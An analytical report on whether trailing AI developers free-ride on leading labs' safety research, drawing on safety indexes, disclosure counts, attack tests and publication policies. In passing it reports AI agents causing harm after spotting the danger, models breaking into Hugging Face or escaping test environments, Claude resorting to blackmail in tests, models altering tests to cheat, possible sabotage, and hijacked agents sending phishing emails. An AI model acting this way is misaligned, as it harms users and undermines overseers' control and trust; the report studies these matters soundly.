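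How the companies rank on resistance to attack depends on the test. In *aiXamine* (2026), Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-27B scored 99 out of 100, slightly ahead of Claude-4.5 with 98. Google's Gemini 3 scored 70 overall, but only 20 on the part of the test where the attack adapts to the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 52 overall. Qwen's score shows that a trailing developer can match the best on a particular kind of safety, although the attacks are publicly known and Alibaba may have trained against them. A later Qwen model of the same size came last in the shutdown tests.

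*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated incidents in which AI agents had caused harm and tested five models on them, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models caused harm in 14% to 28% of sessions, excluding cases where the tools themselves were harmful as soon as an agent used them. Usually the task called for the harmful step or the agent never identified the danger. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the danger and went ahead in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of 49.

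Leading and trailing developers have also both had accidents during testing. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. According to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*, the research firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment built by the British institute. A follower that copied the leaders' methods perfectly would still have the problems those methods haven't solved.

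### Whether a weaker model needs less protection

Trailing developers can argue, with some justification, that their models need less protection because they are less capable. Whether a model would refuse a dangerous task matters little if it can't do the task. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious level of attack on any of 41 software flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

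Anthropic's safeguards may have helped keep Moonshot's Kimi K3 weak at hacking. American officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced hacking answers out of the data. If so, a follower's model became safer because it copied a leader's. This is speculative, and Moonshot could remove the effect by training on hacking data from elsewhere.

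Concordia AI rejects the general argument, stating that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk". The simulated network attack shows why. The best publicly released closed model completed it in 7 of 10 attempts with its filters off, and Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10. If the filters let through a share g of attempts when they are on, an attacker using the closed model succeeds with probability

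0.7g,

compared with 0.1 for Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from trying. The weaker model is the more useful one to the attacker whenever g is below one in seven.

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Both numbers are rough, since one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the first failure and lock the attacker out. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone directs it to and gives it a way in, but many organizations have such systems.

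The reply that trailing models are less capable is weaker still for harm to a model's own users. An agent that can send email and open files already has the access it needs to do damage, and following an attacker's instructions takes no unusual skill. In simulations that CAISI ran in 2025, hijacked agents built on DeepSeek's models sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details, even though those models were well behind the frontier at the time.

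Capability is a better guide to the dangers that only the most advanced models pose, such as carrying out a long, complex attack against well-defended targets or permanently escaping human control. A developer that sets its precautions by capability alone will overlook other dangers. Concordia's results would probably put the August version of V4 Pro in DeepSeek's lowest release tier in every area, so it would need only an ordinary safety assessment, even though its safety scores fell by 40 points or more under attack.

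## What trailing developers spend and disclose, and whether borrowing explains it

AI developers rarely publish what they spend on safety. The few public amounts are mostly grants to outsiders. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund for alignment research that the UK AI Security Institute created, and Google DeepMind has a fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collects such figures, found no comparable programme at Meta, xAI, Mistral or the three Chinese companies it covers. But grants are a poor guide to what a company spends on making its own models safe, so outsiders have to rely on indirect measures.

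Staff counts are the closest measure of spending, although each company decides who counts as a safety researcher. Papers cover only the new research that a company chooses to share, not the routine work of fitting safeguards to each model. Disclosed test results prove that somebody ran a test, but a company that tests in private looks the same as one that doesn't test. Scores from outside evaluators show how a model behaves, but they are poor evidence of how much its developer spent, because a company that skilfully copied other companies' safety methods could score well with few safety staff and no papers.

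### How independent reviewers grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

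The institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F), averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

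The table gives the overall scores, the grades in three of the domains, and the number of safety papers the institute counted from 2023 to May 2026.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | 40 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F | 9 |
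| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | F | 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | 0 |

The leaders are well ahead, although even Anthropic earned only a C+ overall. (OpenAI's grade is a C in the institute's summary table but a C+ in the report's text. Its score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 that a C+ represents, so the C is probably right.) Small differences further down aren't meaningful. If one of four reviewers in a domain marks a company a third of a grade higher, the company's overall score rises by about 0.01, which is the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba.

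A low grade can mean that a company does little safety work or that it discloses little about it, and the institute admits that it often can't tell which. Some indicators don't measure safety work. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Another records whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. A company could reject that policy position and still spend heavily on safety.

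Z.ai and Alibaba failed on risk assessment but got a C- for current harms, ahead of Meta and xAI. The current harms grade depends largely on public safety benchmarks, which let reviewers see how models behave, though it also covers privacy, serious incidents and military use. A company that had successfully borrowed its safeguards would show this pattern, but so would one that tested extensively without disclosing it.

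The scores are also getting old. DeepSeek's predates both the assessment it commissioned from Concordia AI and its risk policy, and Mistral's predates Shieldstral.

### Papers and staff

The paper counts cover research relevant to extreme risks, such as methods for overseeing advanced models, studies of their internal workings and tests for dangerous abilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the tracking site AI Lab Watch, compiled the list of papers up to July 2025. The Future of Life Institute extended it to the end of May 2026 and added xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies.

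Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published 114 of the 127 papers. They published 22 in 2023, 34 in 2024, 38 in 2025 and 20 in the first five months of 2026, so their lead in published research is not new. Meta published five papers in 2024, one in 2025 and three in early 2026. Alibaba has published one or two a year since 2024.

A company can score zero in this count and still have published work on safety. DeepSeek described its filter and safety tests in the peer-reviewed paper on R1, but the institute credits it with no papers. The list also leaves out model cards and gives a short study the same weight as a large team's year-long project. Still, these problems are too small to account for a gap of 114 to 13.

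Staff numbers are much scarcer. The institute asked each company how many full-time technical employees worked in teams focused on safety research, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta described their teams without giving their size, so Z.ai's figure can't be compared with theirs.

Z.ai said its team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building filters, and it listed no group doing longer-term research. The company also told the institute that it records all internal use of its models, checks the records for unusual behaviour, and has held at least one emergency drill in the past year. This work costs money but produces no papers. The institute relied on Z.ai's own account, as it did with the other companies that replied.

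### How often Chinese developers disclose tests

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, counted how many Chinese models had safety results published for them. It reviewed 857 releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that SemiAnalysis could match a published result to 31 releases, of which only nine (1.1% of all releases) had results by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, though the companies may have tested those models privately. The other 13 presumably came with some discussion of safety but no results for the particular model.

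Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, gives more detail on the count. A release qualified only if there were specific published results for that version of the model, on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. Sixteen releases got their results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. (The timing of the other six is unclear.)

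DeepSeek's R1 shows why the date matters. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025 without detailed safety results, then published them that September with the peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. It would therefore be wrong to say that DeepSeek never disclosed any, and R1 counts as a late disclosure under SemiAnalysis's rules.

The percentages probably make the companies look more secretive than they are about their main models. The 857 releases average about 95 per company, so they must include many minor versions and different sizes of the same model. A developer that published full results for its best model and none for nine smaller variants would have a disclosure rate of 10%.

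But the small variants don't fully explain the missing results, since Antipov reports that 93% of the reasoning models, which are improving fastest, had none published either. Most of the nine documents available at launch were narrow. Four described how the model behaved, and three covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The one for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of such abilities.

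SemiAnalysis did not count American or European releases. The leading American companies publish long safety reports with their main models, but they also release minor versions. Without a count under the same rules, nobody can say how much more often they disclose results.

Several Chinese companies have done more since the count ended. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page document on its Hy4 model that included independent evaluations of severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and Alibaba added guardrails to its newest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. Thorbecke treats the 3.6% as the share of models released with a safety report, but the share with results at launch was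 1.1%, so the article makes the starting point look better than it was.

The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim that trailing developers invest little in safety. Most of them publish little safety research and few test results, and some have made no visible effort to prepare for severe risks. How much they spend on safety without disclosing it is still unknown.

### Whether borrowing is the cause

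If followers do little safety work because they can use the leaders' research for free, the companies that invest least in safety should borrow the most. Well-funded companies near the frontier should not score low on safety, because they can afford the work and they meet new dangers soon after the leaders do, before there is much research to copy. Followers should also do more safety work when the leaders publish less.

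**It is not clear that the developers who invest least in safety borrow heavily.** The best-documented borrowing is at Reflection and Mistral, and both added substantial work of their own. Mistral comes closer to the critics' description, because it has the lowest score in the index and relied heavily on public data for Shieldstral. DeepSeek also scored badly, but there is much less evidence that it borrowed safety research.

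A company that hides its safety spending will usually hide its borrowing too, so this comparison might miss the heaviest free-riders. Even a strong link between borrowing and low effort would not prove that one caused the other, as the moderate and reluctant followers in the economic model illustrate.

**xAI had money and still scored low.** When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, the deal valued xAI at about $250 billion. Yet xAI scored 0.65 on the index, and the institute found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. The valuation isn't cash, and xAI's models trail the leaders', but testing for dangerous capabilities costs little compared with training a model. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written before GPT-6 came out, estimates $25 million for such testing and $25 billion to $75 billion for training GPT-6. The tests would therefore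 add at most 0.1% to the cost. The estimate is rough, and the post reports that people at AI companies said most of the cost would come from complexity and staff. Even at ten times the estimate, testing would add at most 1%, which is too little to explain xAI's score.

Rich and poor companies alike can free-ride on published safety research. Since the same papers are available to all of them, the papers' existence can't by itself explain why one company does more than another.

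Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, which covered loss of control for the first time, and had given outside groups, including Apollo Research and SecureBio, access to a new model before release. But it had also replaced a promise to stop development at the most dangerous capability level with a promise to continue with safeguards.

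Both companies could read the same research during those months, so something else must have made the difference, such as new management, new products or pressure from regulators. Some of xAI's fall may not reflect its safety effort. For the first time since the index began, it didn't answer the survey, and reviewers marked it down after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others, including minors.

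**Z.ai may free-ride on other labs' safety research but not on their testing.** It has no safety papers on the institute's list, and its safety staff work on filters and jailbreaks. One would expect a follower to divide its effort and money this way if the leaders' research were free and useful but their testing couldn't be copied.

Similarly, DeepSeek has invented methods for making models more capable, such as the training algorithm GRPO, in a field where the leaders keep much of their work secret. The institute credits it with no research on extreme risks, where the leaders publish a great deal. Crowding out would produce this result, but DeepSeek might have made the same choice if the leaders had published nothing in either field, because better capabilities attract users and research on rare disasters mostly doesn't.

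**Followers did more as the supply of free research grew.** From 2023 to 2025, Google DeepMind's yearly count fell from 13 papers to nine, but Anthropic's rose from seven to 20, so followers had more to borrow. If the leaders keep up the pace of early 2026, they will publish about 48 papers this year. No episode so far shows what happens when the leaders stop publishing.

DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment and drafted a risk policy, and both drew on published tests or frameworks. Its borrowing and its own effort seem to have risen together. This fits crowding in better than crowding out, in which a follower would treat free research as a substitute and cut its own effort as more became available.

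This is still weak evidence that publication caused the increase, because a lot else changed in 2026. DeepSeek's models became more capable and so more dangerous. Thorbecke reports that Chinese officials announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use, and that a new version of the government's safety framework added loss of control to its list of risks. Money also became less of a constraint. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent. The $25 million that Astral Codex Ten allows for testing would be about 0.2% of that.

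Borrowing could therefore plausibly explain why followers write so few safety papers, but much less plausibly why they fail to test models or publish results, because nobody else can do that work for them.

### Other explanations

Followers may invest little in safety for reasons that would remain if the leaders stopped publishing. Much of the cost of testing is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. For example, $25 million is a thousandth of a $25 billion training run but half of a $50 million one. A developer that gives its weights away also earns nothing directly from the people who download them, so it may gain little from making them safer. The law may matter too. Antipov reports that Chinese regulation mostly covers applications, content and the behaviour of agents, and that developers of the most advanced models don't have to test for dangerous capabilities.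 This would help explain why DeepSeek's filter checks for breaches of local law while so few Chinese developers publish tests for biological risks. But law can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral finished last in the index despite being based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than most places. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) also has the impression that Chinese companies expect AI to match human abilities but not to surpass them by far, which would make losing control of it seem a remote danger. The index's reviewers say that Mistral's leaders play down such risks too. Finally, some developers regard open release as a safeguard in itself, and someone who sees concentrated power as the main danger will care less about guardrails. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a DeepSeek engineer, Liu Shengyu, who wants the most advanced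 AI to be cheap and open to everyone because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it.

### What evidence would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a record, taken several times a year, of the staff and computing power that trailing developers devote to each safety topic. A researcher could then compare topics on which leading labs had just published with topics on which they hadn't.

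Suppose a leader releases a complete set of tools for preventing cyberattacks and nothing on biology. A follower has ten people working on each subject before the release. A year later it has six on cyberattacks and twelve on biology. If the two teams would otherwise have changed by the same number, the effect of publication on the cyberattack team is

(6 − 10) − (12 − 10) = −6.

The simple before-and-after figure of −4 would leave out the growth the team would have had without the free tools. If the cyberattack team had instead grown to 15, the estimate would be +3, a sign of crowding in.

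The calculation can mislead if the follower moves people between teams. It may have transferred two cyberattack specialists to biology because the free tools left them with less to do. The biology team would then no longer be a fair comparison, and the follower's total safety staff would have fallen only from 20 to 18. Publication would have let the company shift some effort to a problem the leaders hadn't solved, which isn't what critics mean by free-riding. A researcher would need total safety staff as well as the breakdown by team, preferably for many companies.

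Another test, which doesn't require waiting for a new publication, is to look at how much work a follower does on subjects the leaders keep secret. A moderate follower, which spends little because it can borrow, should do its own work on these subjects because there is nothing to borrow, while a reluctant follower, which doesn't care about safety, should still do little. The test could tell the two apart as long as the secret subjects matter about as much to the company as the published ones.

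Internal records could provide even more direct evidence. A memo cancelling a planned filter because Meta or OpenAI had released a free one would be good evidence of crowding out, as a request for more staff after a published test exposed a weakness would be of the opposite. Companies have little reason to show outsiders such documents, but they might answer simpler questions. The Future of Life Institute already asks how many people work on safety, and it could also ask how that number has changed and which projects the company dropped or started after another developer published its work.

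## Why leading labs publish safety research, and what they withhold

In the first five months of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together published about four safety papers a month, by the Future of Life Institute's count. Their rivals can read all of these papers for free. The three companies benefit enough from publishing to keep doing it, but each paper also has drawbacks for them, and there are signs that all three withhold some of their work.

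### What a leader gains

A leading lab has reason to fear accidents at other companies, because officials tend to judge the industry as a whole. In September 2026 the chair of the British parliament's science committee wrote to the minister for AI about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face during a test. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from frontier AI companies, not just OpenAI, were still sufficient.

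A lab therefore also protects itself when it publishes a method that prevents such an accident elsewhere. Anthropic gave a more public-spirited version of this reason in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It wrote that if advanced AI turns out to be dangerous but manageable, the company's main contribution will be to identify the risks and "find and propagate safe ways to train powerful AI systems".

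Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had released in February and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic has said that it wants such scrutiny. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee that it later gave METR internal data "so that an independent organisation could assess" how much AI was speeding up its research.

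The evidence that publication attracts recruits is indirect. DeepMind long prided itself on its groundbreaking papers and being a home for the best scientists, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). After the company tightened its publication rules, a former researcher complained to the Financial Times that it now cared less about sharing results for the public good. Scientists who feel that way will prefer an employer that lets them publish. This is probably especially true of safety researchers, because many of them want other labs to use their results.

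Reputation is a less reliable reward. Anthropic says its motto has been "show, don't tell", and a steady output of research can show that a company takes safety seriously. But a business choosing a chatbot bears only a tiny share of the risk of a global catastrophe, so it has little reason to pay more to a supplier that reduces that risk. Publishing is therefore more likely to improve a lab's reputation among researchers and officials than among customers. It can also backfire. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, many news articles criticised Claude.

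Leading labs also gain influence over standards. In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to make public commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Its risk policy followed six months later, and the EU's code now calls for a broadly similar framework. A company whose methods are already in wide use has less to change when governments write rules. More rules may be coming. In *USA*, a British parliamentary question and answer (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the government says its AI Security Institute will publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

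Anthropic has also suggested that publication could raise other companies' efforts, the effect called "crowding in" in the economic model. It wrote in 2023 that showing how alignment research makes models more valuable might encourage developers to invest more in safety.

### What publication costs

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, lists reasons why managers at a leading lab might keep safety findings private. Its author, then a participant in the MATS research programme, calls it "safety hoarding" when a lab withholds important findings for commercial gain. The essay is explicitly speculative and acknowledges that most unpublished work may have more mundane explanations. For example, good papers take time to write, and many small engineering improvements don't seem worth a paper.

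Some safety findings are commercially valuable. A model trained to write working code may learn to cheat, perhaps by altering the tests that check its work. A reliable way to prevent this makes a lab's product both safer and more useful, but publishing the method lets competitors sell the same improvement. A lab that expects stricter regulation has another reason for secrecy, because it could win customers while its rivals were still working out how to comply.

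The essay's best evidence comes from the self-driving car industry. In a study published in April 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry and found that companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One interviewee called crash data "the new gold". AI companies probably hoard less safety knowledge today, because a car company has to show that its vehicles are safe before putting them on the road, and AI developers face no equivalent requirement in most places. If governments introduced one, safety knowledge would become more valuable and AI companies would be more tempted to hoard it.

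Embarrassment can also discourage publication. A lab may not want to explain why it isn't using an effective but expensive safeguard it discovered, or to advertise a problem it hasn't solved. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the essay's author that it was much harder to publish a problem there without a solution. Yet a follower may need to know about unsolved problems, since its next model could have them and its staff may not know to look for them.

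Publication can also help attackers, and on this point the essay favours secrecy. Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that makes a model explain how to build a weapon. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can block the phrase, and the researcher can then publish safely. If people have downloaded the weights, nobody can fix every copy, and a published attack may work on them indefinitely. Followers release open weights more often than leaders do, so careless publication of attacks would do the most harm through followers' models.

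Tests lose value once their contents are public, as WMDP and the shutdown scenarios illustrate. Papers about misbehaviour might also encourage it. The researcher Alex Turner uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that a model trained on text about AIs deceiving people will learn to predict the same behaviour from itself. Turner doesn't want AI pessimists to stop sharing their opinions, partly because their writing makes up so little of the trillions of tokens in the training data. He suggests filtering the data instead, which any developer can do without affecting what others publish.

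### When safety research also improves capabilities

A reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* replied that labs probably don't want to publish much of their safety research by default, because it concerns scalable oversight, which is useful for capabilities. Scalable oversight means supervising models on tasks that people cannot easily check. For example, a person may be unable to tell whether a long program written by a model contains a hidden flaw. A second model can look for flaws and explain them, and the person judges the explanation. The developer then uses those judgements to train the first model.

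Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 40 of them faulty, and reviewers approve all 60 good ones. Without help, the reviewers catch half of the faulty programs and approve the other 20, so 25% of the 80 approved programs are faulty. With help, they catch 80% of the faulty programs and approve the other eight, so about 12% of the 68 approved programs are faulty. If the developer rewards the model for approved programs, better review gives the model less incentive to hide flaws and also teaches it to write better programs. A developer that cared only about capabilities would therefore want this method as much as one that cared about safety.

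Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example. Researchers developed it to make models follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, which helped pay for more capability research. Anthropic maintains that it was safety research because later safety methods, such as constitutional AI, depended on it. In a 2023 statement, Anthropic also listed constitutional AI among the developments that could speed up AI progress. DeepSeek used that method to improve V3's general answers, which shows how a trailing developer can take the capability benefit before the safety benefit.

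Safety research can also speed up a model's release without making it more capable. A company may hold back an agent that deletes customers' files, then release it once a published method makes such accidents rare. If most of the remaining harm would fall on others, the company may release the agent while the risk to them is still too high.

A leading lab deciding whether to publish such work should ask how much it would add to what trailing developers can already do. DeepSeek already uses AI feedback and has invented its own training algorithms, so another general paper on oversight might improve its capabilities only a little. A detailed recipe for training a model to do AI research would probably add much more. Some researchers think that published work on extreme risks helps safety more than capabilities overall, while others want interpretability findings, which explain how models work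 internally, kept private if they could significantly advance frontier capabilities. Nobody has measured the effects of publication on safety and capabilities well enough to settle the disagreement.

Secrecy also affects some competitors more than others. A former OpenAI employee told the essay's author that breakthroughs tend to spread informally between labs. The author thinks such talk could help labs in the same city but is unlikely to reach China. If so, withholding a paper would do more to keep it from the Chinese followers and Mistral in France than from the leaders' closest rivals.

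### What the labs publish and hold back

Anthropic continues to publish work that others can build on. *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reports unfinished ideas and minor results that the company's interpretability team was unlikely ever to write a paper about. One post concerns sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler parts that researchers can examine. The team asked readers to treat the posts like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. This format removes one innocent reason for not publishing, the work of writing a full paper.

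Anthropic has also described how it trained Claude to translate its own internal numbers into readable text, which could make dishonest reasoning easier to detect. A trailing developer could try the same method because it has access to its own model's weights, but it would have to train a translator for that model and check the translations for accuracy.

Rival leading labs also use this research. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about how his Google DeepMind team changed direction, Neel Nanda begins with Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was in a test, which he counts among the work that influenced him. Anthropic's publication may therefore have changed what a well-funded competitor worked on without reducing how much it did. Such an effect would not show up in total spending figures.

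Google DeepMind became more restrictive about publishing research in 2025. Seven current and former research scientists told the Financial Times that the company had introduced tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's extract from the Financial Times report says that "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release findings that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad.

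Most of this concerns capability research. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company now publishing its 2017 papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But a paper showing a weakness in Gemini could easily be safety research. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company reportedly also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind's yearly count of safety papers has fallen, which fits the reports, but the numbers are too small to prove that the new rules caused the fall.

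If the six-month embargo covers safety papers, its effect depends on how far a follower trails the leader. A follower six months behind would read about a problem just as its own models reached the capability level at which the leader had found it. A follower four months behind would already have spent two months at that level without the warning. Either would then need more time to adapt the solution.

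Labs also sometimes publish test results late. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and published a six-page model card three weeks later. Fortune (2025) reports that British lawmakers called the delay a breach of trust and complained that the card contained no substantive detail about outside evaluations. The delay mattered more to people using Gemini during those three weeks than to trailing developers, who lost little because they cannot learn how their own models behave from Gemini's scores.

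Current and former OpenAI staff have given conflicting accounts of how much of its safety work is published. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it was not. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of the company's research on existential risks was published. They may both be right, because French-Owen had mainly seen practical work on abuse, self-harm, biological weapons and attacks that hijack a model. If OpenAI keeps that practical work private, trailing developers can read its research on existential risks but not much of what they need for filters and jailbreak defences, which Z.ai says its safety staff work on. Steven Adler, another former employee, said that he had met resistance at OpenAI to publishing research that drew attention to existential risks.

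In 2023, a senior Anthropic researcher told the essay's author that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. Another said in 2025 that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. These are only a few conversations, held before Anthropic rose to the top of the capability rankings, with people who had reason to speak well of their employer.

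### Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment

The clearest recent case of withholding concerns evidence about capabilities. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's list of that access, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes measurements from training runs, the computing power used in each area, internal models' test scores and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up.

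METR published that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop AI research from speeding up further.

That material would presumably help a trailing developer speed up its AI research, not stop a model from deceiving its users, so withholding it isn't evidence that Anthropic is keeping safety methods to itself. It is consistent with Anthropic's 2023 statement that it generally doesn't publish capability research because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress.

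METR's work on misbehaviour has involved less secrecy. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of an earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and METR (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

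Capability evidence still matters for safety, because it shows how soon dangerous systems might arrive and whether a company is following its own risk policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers cannot fully check that judgement because they cannot see all the evidence behind it.

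White acknowledged on 4 December that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", but she refused to give the committee the full report. The committee's chair, Byrne, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

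Byrne's request shows a weakness in Anthropic's justification. The risk of helping other developers is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a confidential copy would help them only if it leaked. Under its terms, METR could at least state which of its conclusions depended on redacted material. Readers of Anthropic's February risk report had less protection. The report relied on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic did not publish, and METR did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate.

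### Making followers pay for their own research

Withholding safety methods needs a different defence. *On closed-door AI safety research* favours openness, but it mentions some possible benefits of secrecy that critics of free-riding could build into a case for publishing less:

1. Without the leaders' research, followers would have to pay for their own.
2. Having done the work themselves, they would understand it better and apply it better.
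3. The money and staff would come out of capability research, which would slow the followers down.
4. These benefits would outweigh the harm from less safe models in the meantime.

Whether followers would pay for their own safety research if leaders withheld theirs depends on why they spend so little now. In the economic model, the moderate follower would start doing its own research, while the reluctant one would just lose the free methods. The essay says that less careful labs might need their own teams "in order to comply with regulations or public demand", which assumes they are under outside pressure. Enough pressure would also make them hire people to adapt and test published methods, so the leaders wouldn't need to withhold anything.

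The claim about understanding is more convincing. A team that devises a method knows why each step is there and may notice sooner when the method fails. But Reflection's staff presumably learned a good deal from applying OpenAI's published method to their own model. A follower that had to develop its own method might learn more, or it might settle for a worse one. A follower unwilling to invest anything would learn nothing whether or not leading labs published.

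The slowdown would probably be small. Suppose a follower used 5% of its computing power to replace the leaders' research, and its progress depended only on the remaining 95%. Work that now takes six months would take about ten days longer. The follower might not slow down at all if it could raise more money, and it certainly wouldn't if it skipped safety research.

Those ten days would have to outweigh the harm done by every model released without the withheld methods. Another possible benefit the essay mentions is that embarrassing but minor failures can create pressure for better rules. Its example is from July 2025, when xAI's Grok chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". But xAI could already read the leading labs' research then. Careless companies produce such failures even when leading labs publish their research, and nobody can ensure that the next one will be minor.

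Withholding safety research therefore makes sense only against followers that would quickly replace it, and even then the benefit is modest. But a leading lab can't withhold a paper from those companies while sharing it with the ones that would do nothing to replace it.

### When only cautious labs adopt safety methods

Another argument that circulated among people concerned with AI risk in 2026 is that safety research can make the situation worse when governments don't require labs to use it. More capable labs improve faster, because they attract more investment and have better AI to help with research. Cautious labs progress more slowly than reckless ones, which are more likely to cause a catastrophe. Without regulation, cautious labs adopt new safety methods and reckless labs ignore them, so each new method widens the difference in speed and the most reckless labs end up in front.

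METR's findings at Anthropic support the claim that capable labs speed up, but for now the speedup benefits a relatively cautious company. Anthropic has the highest score in the Future of Life Institute's safety index and the top model in Artificial Analysis's October ranking, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral have the lowest safety scores and trail in capability. This suggests that other advantages have so far outweighed any slowdown from safety work. It doesn't prove that safety work is harmless to progress, since rich companies can spend more on both safety and capabilities.

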